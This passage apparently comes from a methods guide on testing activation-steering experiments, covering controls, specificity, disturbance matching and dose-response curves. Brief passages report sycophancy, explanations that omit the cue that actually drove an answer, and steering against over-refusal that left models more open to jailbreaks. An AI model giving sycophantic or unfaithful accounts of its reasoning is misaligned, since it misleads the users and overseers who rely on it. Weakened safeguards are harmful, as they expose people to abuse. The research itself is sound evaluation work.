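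Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so the factors of 77 and 26 are not estimates for steering in general. They also edited only the last token, but the model may represent the task at other tokens or across several.

### Variables that a probe can read but an edit cannot set

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a text-based grid world, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model reasoned in writing and then chose one of four directions. The researchers measured how settled the model's choice was by interrupting its reasoning at various points and forcing it to choose.

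A probe could predict this decisiveness from the activations at the last 12 or fewer reasoning tokens. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured values, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning. Edits to the same tokens had little success in changing the model's choice:

- Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases. A random direction of the same length did equally well.
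- Copying in a low-dimensional part of the activations from a run that favored another action never produced that action.
- Copying in the complete activations at these tokens produced it in 20.8 percent of cases.

Changing the text worked much better. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move, the model switched to it in every case where it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases where that probability was at least 95 percent.

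This is a weaker example than it first appears of a variable that can be read from activations but not changed by editing them. The probe predicted how settled the model's choice was, whereas the edits were meant to change which action it chose. It may be possible to read the first from activations without being able to control the second through them. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place. The model's preference typically settled about halfway through, with a median of 524 tokens remaining, so later layers could have recovered the original choice from unedited tokens.

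Okcu and colleagues write that their results don't show that the representation is causally irrelevant. One reason they give is that no steering direction is known to work in this model.

### Positive controls for failed edits

Such a direction would have served as a *positive control*, an edit that should work if the experiment can detect an effect. If a researcher edits the number at "hall" and the verb stays the same, the network may not use the number at that site, but the edit may also have been too weak, or the site may have little influence on the verb. The last two explanations become less likely if another edit of similar size at the same site does change the verb. If no edit there changes it, the first edit's failure is not evidence against the representation.

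Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied why language models are bad at recognizing AI-written text. Probes on the models' activations could distinguish AI-written from human-written German texts, but the models' own answers were often at or below chance. Laubrock shifted the activation at the last token along the average difference between AI and human texts. As a positive control, Laubrock also shifted it along the direction in which each model's own answers varied.

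Laubrock tested the positive control in 25 combinations of model, type of text and layer, some of which involved other judgments, such as whether a statement was true. The positive control beat comparison directions of the same length in 21 combinations, but in only 16 when Laubrock scaled each comparison direction to the natural variation along it. The second test is fairer because the shifts of equal length often took activations far outside their natural range.

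For Gemma 3 4B on newspaper texts, the authorship direction did no better than the comparison directions in either layer tested. At layer 22, the positive control passed the fairer test, so the failure is some evidence that the model's answer doesn't depend especially on the authorship direction. At layer 28, the positive control failed that test too, so the null result there is much less informative.

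Laubrock derived the positive control from the answers it was supposed to change, much as Khorasani and colleagues derive their edits from the output. This circularity is acceptable in a positive control, which only needs to show that an edit at the site can affect the answer, but it would be a serious weakness in evidence for target engagement.

In six of the 17 authorship combinations, the authorship direction had a clear effect opposite to the intended one. Shifting a text's activation toward "AI" made the model more likely to answer "human". Laubrock warns against treating this as independent evidence that the models use the authorship information in reverse, because they produce their answers from the same activation that the edit changed. If the answer depends roughly linearly on that activation, adding the average difference between AI and human texts must reproduce the average difference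 between the answers to them. Across all 25 combinations, the edit's effect and the difference in answers had a correlation of 0.91. Edits at earlier layers or at the text's tokens would have been a more independent test, but Laubrock did not run them.

In Shih and colleagues' experiment, the full-strength function vector can serve as a positive control for the failed transplant. It shows that editing that token and layer can change the answer, but only with a shift 77 or 26 times the natural size. A successful natural-sized edit at the same layer would have been a better control, because it would have shown that the experiment could detect the effect of a change as small as the transplant.

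## Specificity: whether other edits of the same size do as well

At full strength, a function vector changes many of a model's answers. Before crediting the task that the vector is named for, a researcher has to know what other vectors of that length would do. Suppose a "plural" vector changes the verb in 80 percent of sentences and an unrelated vector of the same length changes it in 60 percent. Only the remaining 20 points count as evidence that number matters. *What Would Falsify It?* defines the measure in this way:

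specificity = effect of the edit − effect of the comparison edit

The result depends heavily on the comparison edit, which would ideally match the real edit in everything except which variable it targets. The face site was meant to do this in Groen's brain experiment. No edit does it perfectly, so researchers use several that fall short in different ways.

### Four kinds of comparison

| Comparison edit | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
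|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | The site and the length of the added vector | How strongly later layers respond to it |
| Random direction within the main activation subspace | Also keeps to directions along which natural activations vary a lot | How strongly later layers respond, and how much it overlaps with the real direction |
| Random direction scaled to disturb unrelated text equally | The average change in the model's predictions on that text | The length of the vector, and what it does to the behavior under study |
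| Direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels | The examples and the fitting procedure | How much it still overlaps with the real direction |

Random directions of equal length are the usual control in steering work, including in tests of whether models recognize an evaluation, but they are a weak control. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.014 for the 5,120 numbers in the residual stream of Qwen3-14B. Nearly all random directions are therefore almost perpendicular to the direction being tested, and many of them may have little effect on later layers. The vector (2, −2) in the verb example has this weakness because it changes only the noun's kind.

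Some claims fail even this test. The function vector that Shih and colleagues built for Qwen scored 0.544, while comparison directions of the same length scored between 0.612 and 0.665. Their vector for Llama passed easily, scoring 0.824 when the comparison directions scored at most 0.085.

A random direction is a stronger control if it lies within the main activation subspace, the few directions along which natural activations vary most, because later layers are more likely to respond to changes there.

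Scrambling the labels tests the fitting procedure. The researcher randomly reassigns the "plural" and "singular" labels among the same examples, then builds a new vector from them. If the prompts or the fitting method produce an effective vector whatever the labels are, the vector built from scrambled labels should be effective too.

### Why equal length need not mean equal disturbance

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Researchers often measure the disturbance by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the edit. If p(w) is the probability of token w without the edit and q(w) is its probability with it, then

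KL = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

This is zero if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use a standard approximation to relate length to disturbance. Let v be a direction of length 1 and c the strength of the edit. The KL divergence is zero at c = 0 and can't be negative, so its slope there must also be zero. For small edits it therefore grows with the square of c:

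KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, and vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the next token changes as the activation moves along v. If vᵀFv is 4 for one direction and 0.04 for another, an edit along the first causes 100 times as much disturbance as an edit of the same length along the second. An edit along the second has to be ten times as long to cause the same disturbance.

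Now let s be a score for the behavior under study and ∇s its gradient, so that a small edit changes the score by about c(v·∇s). Setting the KL divergence to a chosen value κ determines c, which gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Luo and colleagues measure κ on neutral prompts unrelated to the behavior. Because κ is the same for every direction, the comparison shows how far each one moves the behavior for the same disturbance to the model on those prompts.

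The approximation holds only for small edits, so they searched for each strength by trial instead of calculating it. The match also depends on which neutral prompts are used, because two directions that disturb everyday instructions equally might affect computer code very differently.

### SteerCheck's 960 comparison edits

Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. They built it with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the difference in activations between paired examples of the desired and undesired behavior. They drew 320 directions from each of three families and scaled every edit to a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts.

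On 128 test items, the real vector moved the logits by 4.23 on average in the intended direction. The comparison edits did as follows.

| Comparison family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws at least as good as the real vector | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random within the eight main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

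To build a sign-randomized direction, the researchers flip a coin for each pair of examples and swap the two if it lands heads. At their preregistered threshold of 0.01, the real vector passed the comparisons with both kinds of random direction but failed the one with sign-randomized directions. It would have passed all three at the more common threshold of 0.05.

The second part of the preregistered test looked at the items where steering worked worst. The seventh-smallest of the 128 effects was −1.5, a shift toward sycophancy, and it did not beat any of the three families. Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know how reliably this part would detect a real effect.

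### Scrambled directions that still point the same way

The four sign-randomized directions that did as well as the real vector were also similar to it, with cosines from 0.80 to 0.93. About a quarter of all the sign-randomized directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, while the random directions almost never exceeded a few hundredths.

In the verb example, "the keys" minus "the key" is (2, 2), and so is "the pilots" minus "the pilot". If we randomly swap the members of each pair, the average difference is (2, 2), (−2, −2) or zero. Half of the nonzero results are identical to the real vector, so the real vector would fail this comparison even though it is a perfect plural vector.

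In general, let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the real direction, scaled to length 1. With n pairs, the part of a sign-randomized vector that lies along u typically has size rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The length of the whole vector is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the typical size of the cosine:

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples does not solve the problem. For the anti-sycophancy vector, A was 0.606 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.577. Luo and colleagues simulated the same calculation for 21 combinations of model, behavior and layer, all using Qwen-series models, and found spreads between 0.44 and 0.92.

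The p-value is still valid. The test assumes that if the labels meant nothing, the members of each pair could just as well have come in the opposite order. The real labeling would then be one random pattern among many, and it would rarely rank in the top 1 percent, however similar the patterns are. Passing the test is therefore evidence that a vector's labels matter.

A failure is much harder to interpret, because some of the comparison directions are nearly identical to the vector being tested. Four of them doing as well is no evidence that a direction unrelated to sycophancy would have worked. The comparison is also hardest to pass for good steering vectors. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering succeeds more often when the differences within individual pairs point the same way as their average, which also tends to make A large.

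Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value. Another option is to swap exactly half of the pairs, so that whatever the pairs have in common cancels. Luo and colleagues did this in a later experiment, with eight swaps in every block of 16. But the procedure can then never draw the real labeling, which has no swaps, so the usual justification for the p-value doesn't strictly apply.

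That later experiment also showed that a vector could pass this demanding test. A vector for continuing English text in French passed every part of it in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these passes held under a conservative check that allowed for slightly unequal odds between the two orders of a pair.

### What the anti-sycophancy vector is specific to

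Pooling all 960 comparison edits gives a rough picture of how the effect depends on direction.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Direction matters, because edits that point the opposite way make the model more sycophantic. But fully random directions produced 26.5 percent of the real effect on average, so about a quarter of it required no information about sycophancy. A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 produced almost three quarters of the effect, so a large effect is poor evidence of having found exactly the right direction. These figures come from a single behavior, layer and model, and the three families differ in more than their cosines.

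A more basic concern is that the vector may contain a tendency to say no, or to contradict the user, because in the examples used to build it, the desired answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". None of the three families can test for this, because a vector for contradiction would beat random directions just as easily.

Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector on 64 facts, presenting each fact both with a user who was wrong about it and with a user who was right. They used two models and two scoring methods. Steering raised the score for correcting mistaken users in all four combinations, but in three it also lowered the score when the user was right. A vector that made the model oppose the user would explain that drop, but one that made the model more truthful should not have caused it.

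### A cue direction and its scrambled twin

*What Would Falsify It?* asks whether a model draws on what caused its answer when it explains that answer. To create a known cause, Arshia Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert favored a particular wrong option. In Llama-3.2-3B, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 percentage points, but fewer than 1 percent of the model's explanations mentioned the cue.

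Eftekharizadeh then looked for the cue in the model's activations at the end of the question, using a linear model to estimate how each cued option shifted them. On new questions, the linear model accounted for about 95 percent of the difference between activations under two different cues (R² = 0.95). Erasing the corresponding direction moved the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation 0.28 percent of the way toward its prediction under the other cue.

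The effect was tiny but statistically clear, and in all three repetitions it exceeded the effect of a random direction matched to the natural spread of activations. If the random direction had been the only control, the result would have looked like evidence that explanations use the cue.

The other control was a scrambled direction, fitted in the same way after randomly relabeling the options for each training question. Erasing it produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect of erasing the real direction, which exceeded the preregistered limit of 50 percent for the upper end of the confidence interval. Edit size did not explain the difference in effect, because erasing the scrambled direction removed about as much of the activation as erasing the real one (0.83 to 1.04 times).

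The problem Luo and colleagues describe probably affects this comparison too. There were at most seven options, so the shifts they cause span at most six dimensions. An R² of 0.95 means nearly all the differences used in the fit lie within those six dimensions. A scrambled direction is another mixture of the same differences, so it will often overlap considerably with the real one. Erasing a direction has the same effect as erasing its opposite, so overlaps of either sign remove part of the real signal and don't average out as they would if the researcher were adding vectors.

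The scrambled direction may therefore have worked partly because it still carried information about which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test that doesn't isolate the cue's identity, and concludes only that the experiment did not establish that the model used the cue. Reporting the cosines between the real and scrambled directions would help readers judge how much weight to give the 61 to 76 percent.

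The same reasoning applies to patching, where the natural comparison is a different donor run. In Qwen3-1.7B, copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the same scale, where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Copying them from a run with a cue for a different option shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, many of them at the wrong token positions. With the positions aligned, the part of the effect that depended on the donor's cue was −0.0017 (confidence interval −0.041 to 0.022).

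### The fourth model

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same tests on Llama-3.2-1B, and one edit passed. This edit replaced the activation's value along the direction with the value from the run with the other cue, instead of erasing the direction. It moved the explanation by 0.047 percent of the full cue effect. The scrambled directions reproduced only 16 to 23 percent of that shift, and the random directions 1 to 4 percent.

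However, the real edit was almost three times as large as the scrambled one and about twelve times as large as the random one. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled edit as large as the real one would have reproduced roughly 40 to 60 percent, which is around the limit. This difference in size is hard to avoid because this kind of edit moves the activation as far as the two runs differ along the chosen direction, and the real direction was fitted to capture that difference.

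The pass also doesn't show what the model responded to, because changing the cue changed both the option it named and whether that option matched the answer the model had to explain. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass together with both problems and did not adjust the criterion afterward.

### Steering seven behaviors in four models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, obtained much stronger results for ordinary steering vectors. Raj used CAA on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. After choosing the layers and strengths on separate data, Raj tested 109 edits. On average, they moved the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, while all three kinds of comparison edit averaged close to zero.

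Those averages make the controls look weaker than they were. Label scrambling produces directions that point toward the real vector about as often as away from it, so their effects cancel when averaged. Raj also steered each behavior up and down. If random disturbance always made a model less sycophantic, it would count as a success when steering down and a failure when steering up, and would largely disappear from the average. This could be one reason random directions seem to do so much less here than in SteerCheck.

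Raj drew 20 comparison directions of each kind for every edit. The table gives a more informative measure, the share of edits for which the real vector did better than the 97.5th percentile of those draws.

| Model | Equal length | Equal disturbance of unrelated text | Scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 84% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 80% | 70% |
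| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 83% | 79% |

For most edits, neither the size of the vector nor the general disturbance it causes can explain the effect. Directions made from scrambled labels were the strongest controls in every model except Llama 2. In Llama 3.1, at least one of the 20 scrambled directions did as well as the real vector for 47 percent of the edits. Some of those directions were probably near copies of the real vector, as in SteerCheck. Because each comparison used only 20 draws, Raj treats these percentages as descriptive and not as significance tests.

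### Random vectors in X-ray models

In another experiment, most of an impressive gain disappeared when it was measured against the comparison edits. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, tried to improve how well three models recognize pneumonia on chest X-rays. They asked each model for a yes or no answer and steered it with vectors built from descriptions or images of patients with and without pneumonia. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were correct.

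Steering MedGemma toward "pneumonia" raised its F1 from 0.58 to 0.87 at the original cutoff between yes and no. But a vector built only from affirmative and negative phrases, with no medical content, also raised it to 0.87. The model had been answering yes too rarely, so anything that made yes more likely improved the score. When Farina and colleagues chose the best cutoff for each condition on separate images, the unsteered model scored 0.891 and the model steered with pneumonia descriptions scored 0.885.

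Each condition also included 20 random vectors of the same strength. In a model called CheXOne, all three selected vectors scored within or near the random range, as did two of the three in MedGemma. MedGemma's third vector, built from pneumonia descriptions, clearly beat the random vectors at the original cutoff, so its effect was specific to its direction. But it did not improve diagnosis once the cutoff was corrected, so the effect was not specific to the disease.

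The third model, NV-Reason, provides the best evidence that steering can help. With adjusted cutoffs, its F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the text vector and 0.873 with the image vector. But the starting score was very low: a model that said yes to every image would also score 0.769, because 390 of the 624 test images showed pneumonia. The phrase vector raised F1 to only 0.798, which suggests that most of the gain came from something other than a tendency to say yes. Farina and colleagues compared the vectors with random ones only at the original cutoff, so it is unclear whether a random vector could have produced a similar gain in NV-Reason with adjusted cutoffs.

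### Side effects on other behaviors

Researchers also use "specificity" to mean that an edit changes nothing except its target, as Goyal and Daumé (2026) do in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. An edit can be specific in one sense but not the other. A plural vector that really changes the subject's number should also affect later verbs and pronouns, even if no comparison vector can match its effect. Conversely, a random vector might happen to change only the verb.

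In Raj's experiment, the edits stayed within a limit on how much they could reduce accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and most of them beat the comparison directions. Yet accuracy fell by an average of 10 percentage points on grade-school math problems, which were not among those benchmarks. The decline was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions, partly because there were only 64 problems.

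Goyal and Daumé distinguish side effects on unrelated abilities, on closely related behaviors, and on those related behaviors under unusual conditions. They steered models that refuse too many harmless requests, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. All the methods they tested reduced these refusals and left general abilities and the refusal of plainly harmful requests largely intact. But the steered models became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. This happened even with methods explicitly designed to preserve the refusal of harmful requests.

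Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more broadly. They used five steering methods on three models to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and tested the models on 17 datasets. If a dataset's score is y without steering and y′ with it, their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all datasets outside the target)

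Squaring makes improvements count as much as declines of the same size. If one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, entanglement is about 7.1.

Reasoning was hardly affected, with an average entanglement below 2 percent. The largest effects were on social behaviors, such as sycophancy, and on moral and political judgments. Some of these effects are hard to explain by the variable the vector was supposed to represent. When the researchers steered against answers that contradict the given text, Gemma-2-2B moved to the left politically and Llama-3.1-8B moved to the right. Neither change follows from sticking to the text, so the vectors probably contained something else as well. Unpredicted changes like these are the ones that weaken a claim that steering works through the intended variable.

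By default, Siu and colleagues discarded directions that changed the model's predictions on neutral instructions too much, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, entanglement more than doubled in many cases. The filter therefore reduces side effects, but the political shifts show that it doesn't eliminate them. Neutral instructions rarely prompt the model to express political views, so an edit can change those views without raising the average divergence much.

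The researchers also tried conditional steering, which applies the edit only to prompts that resemble the intended targets. For harmfulness, it worked as well as unfiltered steering and had fewer side effects. It did poorly for bias, probably because the prompts about bias were too similar to the neutral prompts used to set the condition. Even where conditional steering works, it limits side effects by leaving the edit out of most conversations, and the vector itself is no more specific than before.

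## Dose response: how the effect changes with the strength of the edit

Most of these comparisons test an edit at one strength, but researchers can also vary the strength and plot the effect. A steadily rising curve looks convincing, partly because of the history of dose-response curves in medicine.

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal. The fifth is the biological gradient, meaning that more exposure goes with more disease. Among doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer per 1,000 was 0.07 for nonsmokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 for those who smoked 25 or more. If cigarettes weren't the cause, the cause would have to be some other feature of life that increases with the amount smoked, and Hill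 argued that such a feature should be easy to detect.

Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) give the gradient less weight in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. In their example, people who drink more may also live in more crowded homes, so tuberculosis could rise steadily with drinking even if alcohol had no effect. A real cause may also show no gradient if it acts only above a threshold, as some allergens do. Hill himself wrote that none of his nine considerations is conclusive or required.

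### Why almost any edit gives an ordered curve

In a neural network the researcher sets the dose, α, so a confounder such as crowded housing can't influence it. But doubling α also doubles anything else in the vector besides the intended variable. An epidemiologist can separate the effects of drinking and crowding by looking for heavy drinkers in uncrowded homes, but varying α can't separate the effects of a vector's parts.

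The order of the effects is also nearly guaranteed at low doses. If s is the score and ∇s its gradient at the activation h, then for small α

s(h + αv) ≈ s(h) + α(v·∇s)

The score rises or falls steadily as α grows unless v is exactly perpendicular to the gradient, which a random direction almost never is. If the score falls, reversing the vector makes it rise.

In the original verb network, the vector (2, −1) points three times as far toward "person" as toward "plural". Adding α times this vector to "the key" raises the score by exactly α, and the verb becomes "are" once α passes 2. A researcher who called it the person vector would see a perfect dose response and might conclude that the network chooses its verb by whether the subject is a person.

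At higher doses, the dose-response curve can bend, or it can stay flat until the dose is high enough, as in the rewired network. The dose at which an effect begins is therefore more informative than whether larger doses have larger effects, but only if the dose is measured in a meaningful unit.

### Units of dose

The simplest measure of an edit's strength is the coefficient α, but α means little by itself because vectors differ in length. Strength can also be measured by the length of the added vector, or by that length divided by the standard deviation of natural activations along the same direction. The example below uses two invented vectors with the same coefficient.

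| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | (6, 8) | (2, 0) |
| Its length | 10 | 2 |
| Natural standard deviation along it | 5 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient | 2 | 2 |
| Length added | 20 | 4 |
| Standard deviations added | 4 | 8 |

A receives five times the dose of B if dose is measured by length, but half the dose of B if it is measured against natural variation. If B has the larger effect, the reason may be that it moved the activation further outside its usual range.

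Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered two models as they wrote stories, and measured doses in natural standard deviations. One standard deviation was 1.689 in OLMo and 0.045 in Gemma, so the same dose in standard deviations added a vector about 37 times as long in OLMo. Yet at eight standard deviations most of Gemma's steered stories became incoherent and none of OLMo's did, so neither standard deviations nor vector length made doses comparable between the two models.

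Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, instead express the dose as a share of the typical length of a residual stream activation. A dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30 percent as long as a typical activation. If that vector is perpendicular to the activation, the activation's length grows by only about 4 percent rather than 30.

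The fourth unit is the size of the change that the edit actually makes to each activation. Adding a fixed vector changes every activation by the same amount, but setting a coordinate to 20 changes it by 20 if it started at 0 and by only 2 if it started at 18. In one experiment in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), the edit for each prompt was a multiple of the difference between its activations and those of a paired prompt. Five of the 16 pairs consisted of two identical sentences, so for those pairs the edit was zero at every dose.

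The choice of unit does not change the order of the points along one direction, but it matters when researchers compare directions, models or experiments. Matching edits by KL divergence avoids some of the problems with these comparisons, because it measures how much an edit disturbs the model instead of how large the edit is.

### Perfect order without much movement

Zhang's main experiments show that the order of the points on a dose-response curve can mean little. To study refusal, Zhang edited up to eight attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B, using differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests. The score was the average log-probability of words like "Sorry" minus that of words like "Sure", measured just before the model's reply. Three ways of choosing heads, two ways of building directions and eight random splits of the data gave 48 curves, each with ten doses from −1 to 2.

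Zhang summarized each curve by the rank correlation between dose and score, which is 1 if every higher dose gives a higher score, however small the increase. It was exactly 1 for all 48 refusal curves.

The sign-reversal test applied the opposite edit to the harmful requests, which should make their scores resemble those of the harmless ones. An edit passed if the new scores were at least twice as far from the original harmful scores as from the harmless ones, which requires closing about two thirds of the gap. None of the 48 edits passed, and the average ratios of the first distance to the second were between 0.07 and 0.15.

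These failures occurred mainly because the effects were too small. Distances have no sign, so a ratio of 0.1 could mean a move of 9 percent toward the harmless scores or 11 percent away from them. A move toward them is more likely, since negative doses also lowered the scores of harmless requests in every curve. The forward edits were also weak, closing about 7 to 23 percent of the gap at a dose of 1. The curves were perfectly ordered but far too shallow to make one kind of score match the other.

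The score may also have little to do with refusing. When Zhang let the model write 16 tokens in response to harmful requests, every reply began with a marker that opens the model's reasoning, so the score compared words that the model was not about to write.

Zhang ran the same tests on multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-4B. The edit was meant to restore the model's preference for the right answer after two options were swapped. Zhang took the edit's directions either from each question's own pair of prompts or from an average over other questions.

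| Task and source of directions | Rank correlation at least 0.95 | Rank correlation at most −0.95 | Passed sign reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, both sources | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Science, own pair | 15 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Science, average | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Humanities, own pair | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Humanities, average | 14 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

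The average directions for science behaved as the formula for small α predicts for directions with no useful content. All 24 curves were almost perfectly monotonic, but half rose and half fell. At a dose of 1, the edited scores were on average no closer to their targets than the unedited scores. Averaging over questions mixes switches between different answer letters, so there was little reason to expect an average direction to favor the right answer on a new question.

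The edits built from each question's own pair worked much better but had less orderly curves. Their success is expected because they use activations from the prompt whose answer they are meant to restore. The curves may be less orderly because the sweep went up to twice the fitted strength and overshot. Ranking these experiments by rank correlation alone would have put the refusal edits first.

### A random direction with its own dose response

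Jung and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story, such as an alliance or a quarrel, would change the relationship between characters. They steered OLMo toward or away from these social events at every token. For comparison, they added one random direction at every dose. Each condition had 100 stories, and another language model, which was not given the condition, labeled the events.

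The table shows how many percentage points the share of social events changed relative to unsteered stories. The random direction's values for doses 1 to 8 follow from the differences Jung and colleagues report between the other conditions.

| Dose in standard deviations | Toward social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
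| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The random direction's effect falls at every step, so its rank correlation with dose is −1. The effect of steering toward social events falls at two steps and has a rank correlation of 0.89. The small changes at low doses could easily be noise, but the random direction's effects at doses of 16 and 32 are statistically clear.

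The real direction still had a much larger effect than the random one. At a dose of 16, they differed by 23.7 points upward and 17.8 points downward. Steering away from social events had the larger effect when compared with unsteered stories, but steering toward them had the larger effect when compared with the random direction. Any disturbance of that size might have caused part of the decline, although a single random direction is weak evidence for this.

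Steering worked clearly both ways only at 16 and 32 standard deviations, so Jung and colleagues do not claim that the model uses this direction when it writes without steering.

### Thresholds and plateaus

An effect that levels off as the edit gets stronger is hard to interpret. Chawla and Dhiman steered a single MLP neuron in Qwen3.5-4B to make a fictional texting partner more emotionally distant. Three language models rated the replies without knowing the condition. Distance generally increased up to a dose of 0.4, with some reversals. At 0.5 it leveled off and the replies became less coherent, so Chawla and Dhiman describe them as vaguer rather than colder. The leveling off probably reflects damage to the text rather than a limit on how distant the character can be.

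*Criterion E2 — Graded Response*, part of an online set of standards for claims about mechanisms, requires an effect that is negligible below some threshold, then grows with the strength of the edit, then levels off. It treats the leveling off as a good sign, arguing that a specific computation eventually saturates, whereas general disruption does more damage as the edit gets stronger.

The presence or absence of a threshold and a plateau does not show whether a mechanism is real. The original verb network does choose its verb by the number at "hall", but its score is −2 + 4α, a straight line with no threshold or plateau. Hill's death rates have no plateau either. The rewired network, by contrast, has a clear threshold at α = 1 because the edit works through a hidden pathway. The units that Liu and Chen planted in language models were also inactive up to a threshold.

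Thresholds and plateaus can also come from the outcome measure. If the original network chooses between "is" and "are" with the usual conversion of logits to probabilities, then

P("are") = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 4α))

At α = −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the probability is 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. A plot of the probabilities therefore has a threshold and a plateau, which a plot of the logits for the same edit lacks.

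Layer normalization also produces plateaus, because it rescales each activation to a standard size. Once αv is much longer than the original activation, their sum points almost exactly along v, so increasing α further hardly changes the rescaled result, even when v is a random direction.

Gemma's results in the story experiment show that general disruption can meet the criterion by producing what looks like a threshold followed by an approach to a plateau. Steering away from social events changed their share by less than 2 points at doses of 1, 2 and 4, then by −13.9 points at 8, −23.7 at 16 and −26.5 at 32. At 16 and 32, every story was incoherent and contained no identifiable events, which Jung and colleagues scored as zero. Steering toward social events gave the same result.

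Two other parts of the criterion are more useful, namely testing at least seven strengths and measuring unrelated performance at each one. Measuring unrelated performance would have revealed what happened in Gemma.

### Designing an informative sweep

A sweep should include doses within the natural range, where a claim about mechanism implies the size of the effects as well as their order. If v is the average difference between plural and singular activations, α = 1 should reproduce the natural difference in the score. The original verb network passes this test, but the rewired one fails it. A partial effect is harder to interpret because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Effects that appear only far above the natural range, like those of Shih and colleagues' function vectors, cannot test the prediction about size.

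Testing both signs helps separate the effect of a direction from general damage. If E(α) is the change in the outcome at dose α, the researcher can split it into two parts:

- part that depends on the sign: (E(α) − E(−α)) / 2
- part that does not: (E(α) + E(−α)) / 2

For OLMo at 16 standard deviations, the part of the effect that depended on which way the researchers steered was 20.7 points, and the part that was the same either way was −3.6 points. For Gemma at 8 standard deviations, the two parts were 1.1 and −12.8 points, so almost the whole effect was the same either way. A large first part doesn't prove that the direction means what its name suggests, since random directions can have one too.

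Every dose therefore needs its own comparison directions, preferably several. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses eight random directions at the same dose and counts an effect only if it lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean of the random directions' effects. Testing against zero would be too lenient, because adding prompts shrinks the standard error until even a trivial effect differs reliably from zero. Adding prompts does not shrink the spread between random directions in the same way.

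Researchers also need to measure coherence at every dose, for the comparison edits as well as the real one. In Chawla and Dhiman's experiment, editing the random neuron at −0.5 made the model incoherent, while editing the selected neuron did not, so a difference in emotional distance at that dose would be weak evidence about what the selected neuron represents. A coherent reply may still fail in other ways. When the researchers asked the character for 9 times 6 at a dose of 0.3, it gave the answer in only one of three attempts and avoided the question in the other two, once with "Who cares about math".

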